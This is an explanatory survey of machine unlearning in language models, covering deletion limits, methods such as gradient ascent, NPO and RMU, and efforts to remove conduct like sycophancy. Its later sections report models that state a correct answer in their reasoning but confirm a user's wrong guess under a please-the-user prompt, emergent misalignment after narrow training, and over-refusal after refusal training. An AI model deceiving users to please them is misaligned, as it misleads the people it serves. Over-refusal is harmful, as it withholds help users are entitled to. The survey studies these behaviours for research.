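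Even a fairly clear category of data is hard to remove completely. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to build a training set of photographs that contained no art. One filter removed images whose captions contained art-related words, and a second removed images that a matching program scored as close to such words. Before filtering, 315 of 10,000 images contained artwork, often incidental things such as tapestries or logos, and afterwards 72 still did. The filters had caught about 77% of it, slightly less than the share that had to be removed before retraining began to weaken Goel and colleagues' backdoor. The same threshold may not apply here, though, because a tapestry in the background is a much weaker signal than a planted trigger.

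Bogen and colleagues argue that a company accused of copying an artist's work can't show that the work never caused the resemblance by retraining its model without it and getting a similar output. The training data may still contain other copies of the work, or pictures based on it. If the resemblance disappeared after retraining, that would also prove less than it seems to, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

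### Five mismatches

Deleted knowledge can return after training has finished, because language models can use information that appears only in the prompt, an ability known as *in-context learning*. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that a user can supply the missing knowledge, and the model will behave as if it had never lost it. They conclude that even exact deletion is not enough to control what a model produces, and that developers will also need to filter content. The problem is greater when the user has to supply very little. A long technical procedure might be hard to find, but anyone could paste in three gushing replies and ask the assistant for another.

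Bogen and colleagues cite this problem in setting out five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what its methods can achieve:

1. Suppressing an output does not replace removing the training data. A law that requires removal may not accept a filter, and a filter may need to keep the very information it is meant to block in order to recognise it.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the output stops. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
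3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs. Somebody could give a retrained model a person's address and other public details, and the model might infer her state of health from what it learned about similar people.
4. A model is also not the same thing as the uses people make of its outputs. A harmless-looking answer can serve a harmful purpose, and no change to the parameters controls what happens to it afterwards.
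5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences. Taking out one set of facts may change answers to questions that seem unrelated, and a filter for Spiderman would probably block lawful parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

Whether the inference about a person's health counts as a failure depends on what she objects to. Bogen and colleagues think an inference from other people's properly obtained data may not be an issue if she objects only to the use of her records without consent. California's privacy regulators take a broader view and treat inferred facts as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone.

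### Skills that deletion has to take away

Faithful deletion can also remove something the developer wants to keep. Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for an ability that a model gains from the forget set and can apply beyond the examples in it. In one of their cases, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning traces, which are worked solutions generated by another company's language model. Several providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The traces make the developer's model better at mathematics in general, and the other company later demands that the developer delete them.

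Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model solves 60% of new problems and would have solved 40% without the traces. Data deletion then requires its score to fall to 40%. If the developer instead trained it to refuse the original problems, it would stop reproducing the disputed solutions but keep the 20 points it had gained from them. A test that used only problems from the forget set would miss this, so Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on new problems that require the same skill. If the remaining data alone would have brought the model to 55%, its score should fall only to 55%.

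Yoon and colleagues admit that deletion is often uncomfortable, because the data may contribute to abilities that make the model useful. They maintain that a method designed to preserve such an ability may be valuable but is not data deletion. Corrupted data is easier to give up. Goel and colleagues expect a model to improve on the affected inputs once that data's influence is removed.

The company would face the same difficulty with its 1,000 flattering conversations, even if it could find every one. Some of them probably also contain good advice about refunds. Deleting them would remove that advice along with the flattery, so an assistant retrained without them might handle refunds less well.

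## How do methods that change what a model says or knows work?

Engineers who want a deployed model to stop producing something usually leave the old training data alone and change the finished model. They collect examples of the unwanted output and fine-tune the model on a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model moves away from its old responses to the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse, or simply changes, on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Methods differ mainly in their forget loss, which also largely determines how each one fails. A few methods rewrite chosen parameters directly, and filters leave the parameters unchanged.

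Many of the tests use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because these people are invented, they can't have been in the model's pretraining data, and researchers can build a retrained reference with only one more fine-tuning run.

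### Gradient ascent

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards. Training moves the parameters down the slope of the loss, and ascent moves them up it:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇ℓ(x; θ_old)

Here x is a text from the forget set and ℓ is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that text. Each step makes the text less probable. The method needs only the forget set and access to the parameters. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the rationale is that training lowered the loss on these texts, so raising it again should roughly undo the training.

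Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which can't fall below zero, but ascent raises it, and the loss has no upper limit. If p is the probability the model gives a word, the loss is 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. Ascent also pushes harder as the model forgets the word. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that word has size 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and close to 1 once the model has almost stopped predicting the word. The same parameters handle all other text, so these updates damage the model's performance there too.

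When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU's authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. They call this deterioration *catastrophic collapse*. A developer could stop early, but the best moment to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a model writes after gradient ascent has made it collapse. When asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, Llama 3.2 1B repeated the word "always". The reply scored perfectly on three standard measures of forgetting because it has nothing in common with the right answer.

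The usual remedy is a retain term. *Gradient difference* adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and another version penalises any change in the word probabilities the original model gave there. Either can reduce the damage, but Li, Wang and colleagues report that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates. *SoK* describes a method that gives the two slopes equal length before combining them:

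g = g_r / ‖g_r‖ − g_f / ‖g_f‖

Here g_r is the slope of the loss on the retain set and g_f is the slope of the loss on the forget set. A small step against g lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, and neither slope can dominate the step by being larger.

### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues derived it from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a way of training assistants on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A forget set contains only rejected replies, so they dropped the preferred half of the formula. What remains depends on r, the current probability of the unwanted reply divided by its probability under the original model:

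L_NPO = (2/b) · E_F[log(1 + r^b)]

E_F is the average over the forget set, and b is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero the loss does too, so unlike the loss in gradient ascent it has a floor. Its slope is the gradient-ascent slope multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With b = 1, the weight falls to about 0.67 once the reply is half as probable as before, and to about 0.02 once it has 1% of its original probability. That reply then has almost no effect on the updates, which come mainly from the other replies. A smaller b delays the damping. With b = 0.1, the weight at r = 0.01 is still 0.77, and as b approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

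NPO slows the drift but does not stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression when the forget examples have little in common. The parameters move a distance proportional to the number of steps under gradient ascent, whereas under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Once NPO training is well under way, each tenfold increase in steps therefore adds about the same distance. The proof does not extend to language models.

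The TOFU experiments fit the theory. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare each unlearned model with the retrained reference, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05. When the task was to remove 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term both passed and kept most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain term, it passed even when the forget set held 90% of the authors. But a high p-value is fairly weak evidence, because it only means the test found no clear difference between the two models.

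Up to a point, the retain term helped forgetting rather than hindering it. On the 10% task, the match with the retrained reference improved as the term's weight rose from 0 to 2, then worsened as the weight rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would tend to do.

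### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so a method that makes one reply less likely must make others more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues found that replies with nearly the same meaning become a good deal more likely, and they call this the *squeezing effect*.

One of their examples concerns an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Before unlearning, the model answered that she usually writes in English to reach readers around the world. NPO cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

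That example is weak evidence, because a model that had never trained on her profile might well guess English. The researchers got stronger evidence from a broader experiment, in which they generated many replies from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model score how closely each one matched the deleted answer in meaning. The most probable replies were the closest matches. In the early stages of unlearning, both gradient ascent and NPO made these replies *more* probable. Gradient ascent later ruined them along with the rest of the model's output, while under NPO they stayed probable. The NPO model's replies also stayed considerably closer to the deleted answers than the retrained model's did.

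Li, Wang and colleagues propose unlearning the paraphrases too. In one version of their method, BS-S, the developer samples several confident replies to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set. In another, the loss also lowers the probability of the words the model ranks highest at each position. Both versions lowered the probability of the original answer and its close paraphrases. BS-S takes extra computation to generate the replies, and neither version directly targets paraphrases the model doesn't currently rate as likely.

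### Representation misdirection

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) targets a model's internal calculations rather than its output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations at one chosen layer when it processes text on the unwanted subject, so the later layers receive little usable information.

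*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describe the method in its usual form, with two terms that amount to squared errors:

L_forget = E_F ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E_K ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the chosen layer's activation for text x during fine-tuning, and h₀(x) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. E_F and E_K are averages over the forget and retain sets. The vector u has length one and points in a random direction, and c sets the target distance along it. The first term pulls activations on all forget texts towards the same arbitrary point. The second keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values. Both terms have a minimum of zero, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

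Li and colleagues began with a direction computed from prompts and only later used a random one. In an early version of the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, they subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic, then added the resulting vector to the original activations. They called this method CUT. They found it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which made it practical to change a model with 34 billion parameters.

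The developer has to choose u once and keep it. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, explain that a new random direction at every step would send the activations one way and then another, so they would stay close to where they started. A random direction is also unlikely to mean anything to the model, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. By the bound that Dang and colleagues prove, with 4,096 dimensions there is at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine between a random direction and any given one is no larger than 0.05. (The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely. RMU's usual recipe draws each component of u between 0 and 1, which favours some directions, so the bound doesn't strictly apply.)

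A distance c that suits one text may be too short for another whose activations are much larger. *Adaptive RMU* therefore sets c to a multiple of the size of each text's original activation.

RMU doesn't need the documents from which the model learned the subject. Li and colleagues used PubMed research papers as the forget set for biology and GitHub passages for computer security. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered retain texts specific to each subject, but Wikitext worked better because training on closely related material risked teaching the model what they were trying to remove.

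That choice made the method imprecise at the edges of the subject. The early version preserved college biology but also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, because the retain set did little to protect it. Misdirection can also produce incoherent text. LUNAR, a 2025 method that Yoon and colleagues describe, replaces the random target with activations that the model produces when it can't answer a question, so that it declines coherently.

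### Refusals and "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to decide what the model should say instead and train it to say that. If ỹ is the new reply, the forget loss is

L_refuse = −E_F[log p(ỹ | x)]

One method is ordinary fine-tuning on the questions in the forget set, with "I don't know" or a polite refusal in place of each answer. A DPO version trains on pairs, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the old answer as the rejected one. Neither method requires the original training data.

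The loss has a floor of zero, so it doesn't keep driving the parameters further away as gradient ascent does. It also requires little change inside the model, because the model only has to begin its reply differently to refuse, and the knowledge behind the old answer can stay where it was. The most common failure is over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to say "I don't know" even to common-sense questions. A retain term can reduce the problem, but someone still has to choose retain questions close enough to the forget set to show where refusing should stop.

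Such replies also differ from a retrained model's output. A model that had never trained on Hsiao Yun-Hwa's profile would probably give a made-up answer or guess English, as it would for any unfamiliar name. Yoon and colleagues therefore regard refusal training as a way of enforcing a policy. This is enough if the developer only wants the model to decline. For a dangerous request, a clear refusal is arguably better than a confident, made-up answer from a model whose knowledge has been removed.

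### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich wanted their model to keep talking normally about Harry Potter, only without the books' content, so in 2023 they trained it on replacement answers. Writing these by hand for several novels would have been very slow. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, summarise how they produced them automatically:

1. They used a "reinforced" model, a version with extra training on the books, which gave even higher scores to words specific to the series.
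2. They compared its scores with those of an ordinary model to find the words most closely tied to the books.
3. They replaced distinctive expressions with generic ones and generated an alternative word for each position in the text.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on these alternatives.

This explains the basketball game. The model still produced a continuation for "Ron and Hermione went", but training had changed its response to the same cues, making an ordinary outing for two friends more likely than anything involving magic.

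At the time it looked like a fast way to remove a whole body of text, but later tests were less favourable. Questions in Russian brought out some of what the model still held about the books. Yoon and colleagues report that, across unlearning methods, paraphrased, multilingual or jailbreaking prompts often recover supposedly forgotten content. They describe training on replacement answers as overwriting behaviour without removing the influence of the data behind it. The experiment's most useful contribution was probably its method of generating replacement answers, since writing plausible alternatives is otherwise the most laborious part of this approach.

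Replacement answers can also harm real people. The unlearned model described Harry Potter as a British actor, which harms nobody, but if a company used the same method on a former customer, the assistant might make false statements about her. At least one benchmark, WPU, tests for such fabrication using Wikipedia biographies.

### Rewriting a single fact

*Knowledge editing* changes one association in a model and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a developer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The edit has two stages.

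First, the developer looks for the part of the model that supplies the answer. For example, they can run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations, then run it again with noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer predicts "Paris". The developer then restores the saved activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer makes the model predict "Paris" again, that layer probably carries the fact.

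Then the developer changes a matrix of parameters, W, in that layer. The matrix turns an input vector k, which the model produces for "Eiffel Tower", into an output Wk that leads later layers to predict "Paris". The developer searches for another output, v, that leads them to predict "Rome". The simplest change that produces it is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For any input at right angles to k, the added part is zero, so the output stays the same. If an input partly overlaps with k, its output changes in proportion to the overlap, which is why an edit can disturb related facts.

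Calculating an edit is fast and needs no original training data, but the edit covers only what the developer specified. An edited model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still recommend it to visitors to Paris. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fact implies other facts, and that someone has to decide how many of them a request covers. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital? In their survey, Xu and colleagues accept editing as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association.

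A method can change a system's answers without changing the main model's parameters. Lizzo and Heck describe SERAC, a system from 2022 that stores edits in a separate memory. When a question arrives, it retrieves any relevant edits and uses a second model to answer as if the edits were true. An operator can undo an edit by deleting its entry, but the original fact is still in the main model.

*Task arithmetic* makes a much broader edit. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted task and calculates how each parameter changed:

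τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Adding τ to the original parameters strengthens the model's performance on the task, and subtracting τ should weaken it. Researchers have used subtraction to reduce toxic and biased text. Subtraction doesn't require gradient ascent, so the loss can't grow without limit, but similar tasks change many of the same parameters. Lizzo and Heck warn that subtracting one task's τ can make the model worse at a similar task, and they describe a method that first estimates the overlap and leaves it out of the subtraction.

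### Erasing a concept

Some methods try to remove a whole concept instead of particular texts or facts. Many rely on the idea that a model represents certain concepts as directions in its activation space. To find such a direction, Dang and colleagues collect two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as questions paired with true answers and with false ones. They train a simple classifier to tell apart the model's activations on the two sets, and the classifier's weights give the direction v.

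If v has length one, subtracting the part of an activation h that lies along it removes that direction:

h_new = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The component along v is now zero and the other is unchanged. Dang and colleagues build this into the parameters by fine-tuning the model so that its activations on forget texts approach h_new, with a constant that sets how much to subtract. They use the same retain term as in RMU.

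They tried this with a "truth" direction in Zephyr-7B, using texts on hazardous biology and computer security as the forget set. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's score on one multiple-choice test fell from 55.0% to 40.0%. Removing a random direction left it at 55.6%. The forget texts weren't about those misconceptions, so the effect spread well beyond them. The model's general knowledge score also fell by about six points. Dang and colleagues designed the method to test what directions do, and they don't present it as a better way to unlearn.

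PISCES, which Xu and colleagues review, targets concepts more precisely. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, ideally with one recognisable idea each. The developer selects the features for a concept and edits the related directions in the parameters. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES did less damage to other knowledge than rival methods and made the concept harder to relearn, though it removed only slightly more of the concept.

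PISCES may leave part of the concept in the model if the autoencoder misses a relevant feature or reconstructs the activations inaccurately. It also doesn't edit the attention parameters, which pass information between words. The edit takes little computation only if someone has already trained an autoencoder for that model, and the reported computation doesn't include that training.

### Filters around an unchanged model

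An operator can also control the model's inputs or outputs without changing its parameters. The simplest filter checks the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both, and replaces anything on a forbidden topic with a standard message.

Other filters change the prompt. *In-context unlearning* (ICUL) puts the examples to be forgotten, with altered answers, before the user's question, along with correctly answered examples from the retain set. In classification tests, it made the model less confident on the targeted examples without lowering test accuracy. It works only while the added examples are in the prompt, and their number and arrangement affect the result. *SoK* also describes systems that keep the forbidden material in a database. When a question matches an entry, the system adds an instruction to the prompt to keep that entry confidential.

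The developer can also adjust the model's scores for the next word. They train an assistant model to remember the forget set and do badly on the retain set, then subtract its scores from the main model's before the system picks each word. This lowers the scores most for words that mainly reflect the forget set. Lizzo and Heck report that such methods preserve general ability well on TOFU, but the operator has to run more than one model for every reply.

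Filters are easy to update and reverse, and some work even if the operator has no access to the model's parameters. They typically fail when the detector misses a prompt or reply it should catch. They also protect only the service that runs them, so anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without them.

Some methods combine filtering with fine-tuning. O³, another method in Xu and colleagues' survey, trains small add-on sets of parameters for successive unlearning requests and uses a detector to determine when they apply to a prompt. It needs no retain set, and it preserved general ability better than competing methods in tests on seven datasets. However, if the detector misses a prompt, the add-on has no effect.

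### How the methods rank

Li, Wang and colleagues compared the main fine-tuning methods, each with a retain term, on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. Each method's overall score is the harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting and general usefulness, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

| Method | 1% of authors removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
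| BS-S | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

BS-S is the researchers' own method, so its top ranking needs independent confirmation. NPO and RMU come close to the retrained reference when 20 authors are deleted, but both fall well short when only two are. NPO's score of 0.63 is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's evidence that it paraphrases deleted answers. The ranking changes on hazardous knowledge, where RMU preserves far more general knowledge than NPO for a similar amount of forgetting.

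SimNPO comes last here because it forgets too little. On the 10% task it scored 0.72 for usefulness but only 0.18 for forgetting. Yet it ranks above RMU in OpenUnlearning, a shared test framework from 2025 whose results Xu and colleagues discuss. OpenUnlearning adds a third score, for privacy, which depends on how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never trained on the forget set. Gradient difference strongly suppresses the deleted answers but differs enough from that reference model to lower its privacy score. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks above SimNPO. It could therefore be a reasonable choice for a company that only wants to stop certain answers, but not for one honouring a deletion request.

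Researchers also disagree about what the methods achieve. *SoK* sorts them by intention. It classes gradient ascent, NPO and task arithmetic as attempts at removal, and RMU, refusals, replacement answers and filters as suppression. But it cites growing evidence that the removal methods may work like suppression too. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression because neither guarantees a match with a retrained model. The loss alone doesn't determine how to classify a method, because a developer can run gradient ascent on the same forget set for either of the aims that Triantafillou and colleagues separate.

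The table below classifies methods by the evidence for their effects rather than by their intended effects. A claim that data has been deleted requires comparison with a model retrained without that data, and remains an estimate unless there is a proof. A claim that a capability has been removed requires at least a *relearning test*, which trains the unlearned model a little further to see whether the material comes back.

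| Method | What it optimises | Does it need the original training data? | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Higher loss on the forget set | Only the examples to be deleted, or similar ones if the target is a behaviour; a retain term needs ordinary text | Suppression; approximate data deletion if it matches a retrained reference |
| NPO | Lower probability of forget-set replies, with a push that fades | As for gradient ascent, plus the original model's probabilities | Suppression; approximate data deletion if it matches a retrained reference |
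| RMU | Activations near a random target on forget texts, and unchanged on retain texts | No; texts on the subject and ordinary text are enough | Suppression; capability removal only if relearning tests support it |
| Refusal training | Higher probability of a refusal | No; it needs prompts on the subject | Suppression |
| Replacement answers | Higher probability of a substitute answer | Not always, though the Harry Potter experiment used the books | Suppression |
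| Knowledge editing | A new answer for one fact, with little other change | No; it needs the fact and some prompts | Suppression of the old answer |
| Task arithmetic | The unwanted task in a copy, before subtracting the change | No; it needs examples of the task | Suppression; capability removal only if relearning tests support it |
| Concept erasure | Removal of a direction or set of features | No; it needs examples that reveal the concept | Suppression; capability removal only if relearning tests support it |
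| Filters | Nothing in the main model | No, but some keep a copy of the forbidden material | Suppression |

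## Can unlearning change a model's conduct?

The users who complained about flattery want the assistant to stop praising weak business plans. Several methods can reduce this kind of bad conduct, often in situations the training examples didn't cover. But the most effective ones also train the model on better replies, which makes them hard to tell apart from ordinary safety training.

### Knowing how to deceive, and deceiving

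A model can give a false answer even when it can produce the correct one. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives an example from QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked directly, the model correctly answers that Concorde was assembled in Filton. Tang and Khanna then add a *system prompt* (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) telling it to please the user, and the user guesses wrong. The model restates the right answer in its reasoning, but its reply confirms the wrong guess.

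The part to remove is the link between a certain kind of situation and a certain kind of reply. Removing what the model knows about Concorde would make the problem worse, since it needs that knowledge to answer honestly. Few people would want to remove its ability to say false things either, since it needs that to write fiction, play games, argue an assigned side of a debate or keep a surprise party secret.

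Similarly, an assistant that didn't know what flattery was couldn't warn a user that a sales e-mail was flattering him. Removing a capability is therefore usually the wrong goal when trying to change conduct, although it may suit behaviour that nobody wants in any situation.

### Early work on toxic and harmful text

The first experiments dealt mostly with that simpler case. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic in 2022, tried it on GPT-2 with toxic comments as the unwanted task. The edited model wrote toxic text less often, with little damage to its general language ability. But measuring how often the model wrote toxic text leaves open whether it could still do so if someone tried to elicit it.

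Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent on their collection of bad replies and reported results that compared well with preference training, using a small fraction of the computation. But their standard of success allowed nonsensical replies, which would not help a user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan.

In 2024 Zhexin Zhang and colleagues described a *ripple effect*. After a model unlearned its answers to some harmful questions, it also gave fewer harmful answers to questions outside the forget set. Unlearning answers about theft, for example, could reduce answers about making bombs. They attributed this to similarities among harmful answers, both in their wording and in the model's internal representations.

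This is some of the best early evidence that unlearning can change conduct, because deleting training data would not be expected to have such an effect. However, the method also trained the model to refuse, so the effect did not come from forgetting alone. Refusal is also an acceptable reply to nearly any harmful question, whereas an assistant that stops flattering users needs a different response to each plan.

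### Bad examples alone, or with good ones

When the forget set contains bad conduct, a method such as NPO makes those replies less probable but does not specify what should replace them. *Preference training* supplies the wanted reply as well. In DPO, the version from which NPO was derived, let r₋ be the current probability of the bad reply divided by its original probability, and r₊ the same ratio for the good reply. The loss is

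L_DPO = E[log(1 + (r₋ / r₊)^b)]

where E is the average over the training pairs and b is a positive constant. If r₊ stays at 1, this is NPO's loss apart from a constant factor.

DPO doesn't guarantee that the good reply becomes more likely, because the loss depends only on how the good reply's probability changes relative to the bad one's. Suppose the bad reply falls to 1% of its original probability and the good one falls to half. With b = 1, the loss is then about 0.02, close to its minimum of zero, even though the model has become less likely to give the good reply. A third option is to fine-tune the model on only the good reply.

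Tang and Khanna compared all three approaches on the same kind of failure. They asked each question with and without pressure, and built each model's forget set from the cases where it answered correctly without pressure but falsely with it. They collected 1,359 cases from R1 (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1) and 2,760 from QwQ-32B. Most involved a user's mistaken belief, and the rest came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. They trained on up to 500 cases per method and tested on new questions.

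The table gives their results for R1 first and QwQ second. *Distillation* here means fine-tuning the model to give the same reply under pressure that it gave without pressure. PACT is their own method.

| Method | Deceptive answers under pressure | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Ordinary system-prompt instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% / 66.6% | 28 / 27 | 82.4% / 94.2% |
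| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 25 / 18 | 82.6% / 96.6% |
| Distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% |

NPO left half of R1's deception in place. Its result on QwQ looks far better, but that figure covers only false claims. Tang and Khanna audited 25 QwQ replies flagged by a text-matching program. Twenty no longer made the false claim but kept the flattering tone. One told the user, "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" By their definition this is no longer deception, but the support company's users were complaining about this same flattery.

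DPO did better, leaving 2.5% of answers deceptive on R1 and 5.5% on QwQ, but it also lowered accuracy. R1 lost 5.7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and QwQ lost 6.7 points on questions asked without pressure.

Distillation removed nearly all the deception, but it also taught the model to disregard system prompts, because the model had generated the honest replies used for training without the system prompt. The model then revealed secrets it had been asked to keep, and QwQ's compliance with the instruction "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%. Tang and Khanna call this *context blindness*. The usual tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect it because they don't use a system prompt.

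PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training) makes two changes to distillation. First, it adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to give in. Second, it uses a retain set of legitimate instructions, such as formatting rules, characters to play and secrets to keep. Both were necessary. The models kept 6 and 9 secrets with the first change alone, compared with 24 and 26 with the second alone. But with only the second change, their reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in just 15% and 40% of cases.

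These results need independent confirmation, because PACT is the researchers' own method and each figure comes from a single training run. PACT uses deceptive replies only to select prompts, then trains the model on good replies. So the most successful method in a paper about unlearning doesn't directly train the model to make any unwanted output less likely.

### Does the change reach new situations?

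A company needs its fix to work on requests that nobody thought to include in the training set. Tang and Khanna tested whether a fix would do this using distillation, and assumed that PACT, which trains towards the same answers, would behave similarly.

The most relevant test for flattery removed the system prompt telling the model to please the user. The original R1 and QwQ still gave in to the user's mistaken belief 16.9% and 8.8% of the time. Distillation cut these rates to 3.9% and 0.0%. NPO cut QwQ's rate to 3.4% but left R1's at 18.5%, no better than before. When users pushed back over three turns, distillation reduced how often the models gave in from 53.8% to 10.2% for R1 and from 76.6% to 3.0% for QwQ.

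The effect was weaker on questions less like most of the training examples. On 300 new MASK questions, where a system prompt gives the model a role with a reason to lie, distillation roughly halved lying about facts, but one model still lied in 21% of its answers and the other in 18%. Such questions made up only 13–18% of the training examples, so the transfer was still substantial.

PACT also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On questions they couldn't answer unaided, QwQ's agreement with a user who was right fell from 82% to 30%, and R1's from 81% to 25%. Their agreement with wrong suggestions also fell sharply, to 4% for QwQ and 2% for R1. A model that can't answer a question unaided can't distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, so some of this loss is hard to avoid. It may be a real problem for a support assistant, since customers often have information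 about their orders that the assistant lacks.

Unlearning conduct poses another difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with knowledge. A model that already behaves well most of the time may show very little of the bad tendency during unlearning, so the method may alter harmless parts of the model instead. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, therefore make the model worse first. They train a temporary add-on on the bad examples, calculate the unlearning update with the add-on active, and then discard the add-on. They also weaken the parts of the update that mostly affect features shared with ordinary text.

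Researchers tested this method on abusive replies about animals and on sycophancy, pairing each bad reply with a normal one to the same prompt or in the same context. Leaving out the temporary add-on removed between 14% and 66% of the benefit for these two behaviours and for a third dataset, which contained facts about real people. It made little difference for hazardous knowledge, which models display without help. Just ten abusive replies gave more than half of the largest improvement, and ninety gave nearly all of it.

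On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard unlearning methods initially reduced abusive replies about as much as RepSelect did, but further training on similar replies fully reversed their effect. Part of RepSelect's effect survived, leaving the probability per word piece about 13% lower than without unlearning. A reduction of that size at every step would leave a reply of 50 word pieces with about 0.1% of its original probability. This figure applies to one particular reply, and the model might still be abusive in other words.

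### Misconduct that spread from narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more widely. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Unlearning might seem ideal for this problem, because developers know which training caused it and still have the model from before that training.

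*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites early work by Soligo and colleagues showing several ways to quickly realign a model with emergent misalignment. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. Quick recovery in a test may therefore depend more on the form of the new training examples than on their content.

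Runjin Chen and colleagues took a related approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared a model's activations when it showed a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it did not. The difference gives a direction for the trait. Shifting activations in the opposite direction while the model runs, known as *steering*, reduces the trait but can also make the model less capable. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged, so by itself it suppresses the trait rather than removing it.

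Unlearning can also cause the kind of misconduct it is meant to remove. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that unlearning refusals in one narrow domain reduced them there, as intended, but also made the models misaligned in other domains. Adding retain examples from the affected domains largely restored the models' behaviour there while keeping refusals low in the original domain. Unlearning's effects on other behaviour can therefore be harmful as well as beneficial, and a developer who tests only the targeted behaviour could miss them.

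### Anthropic's automated researchers

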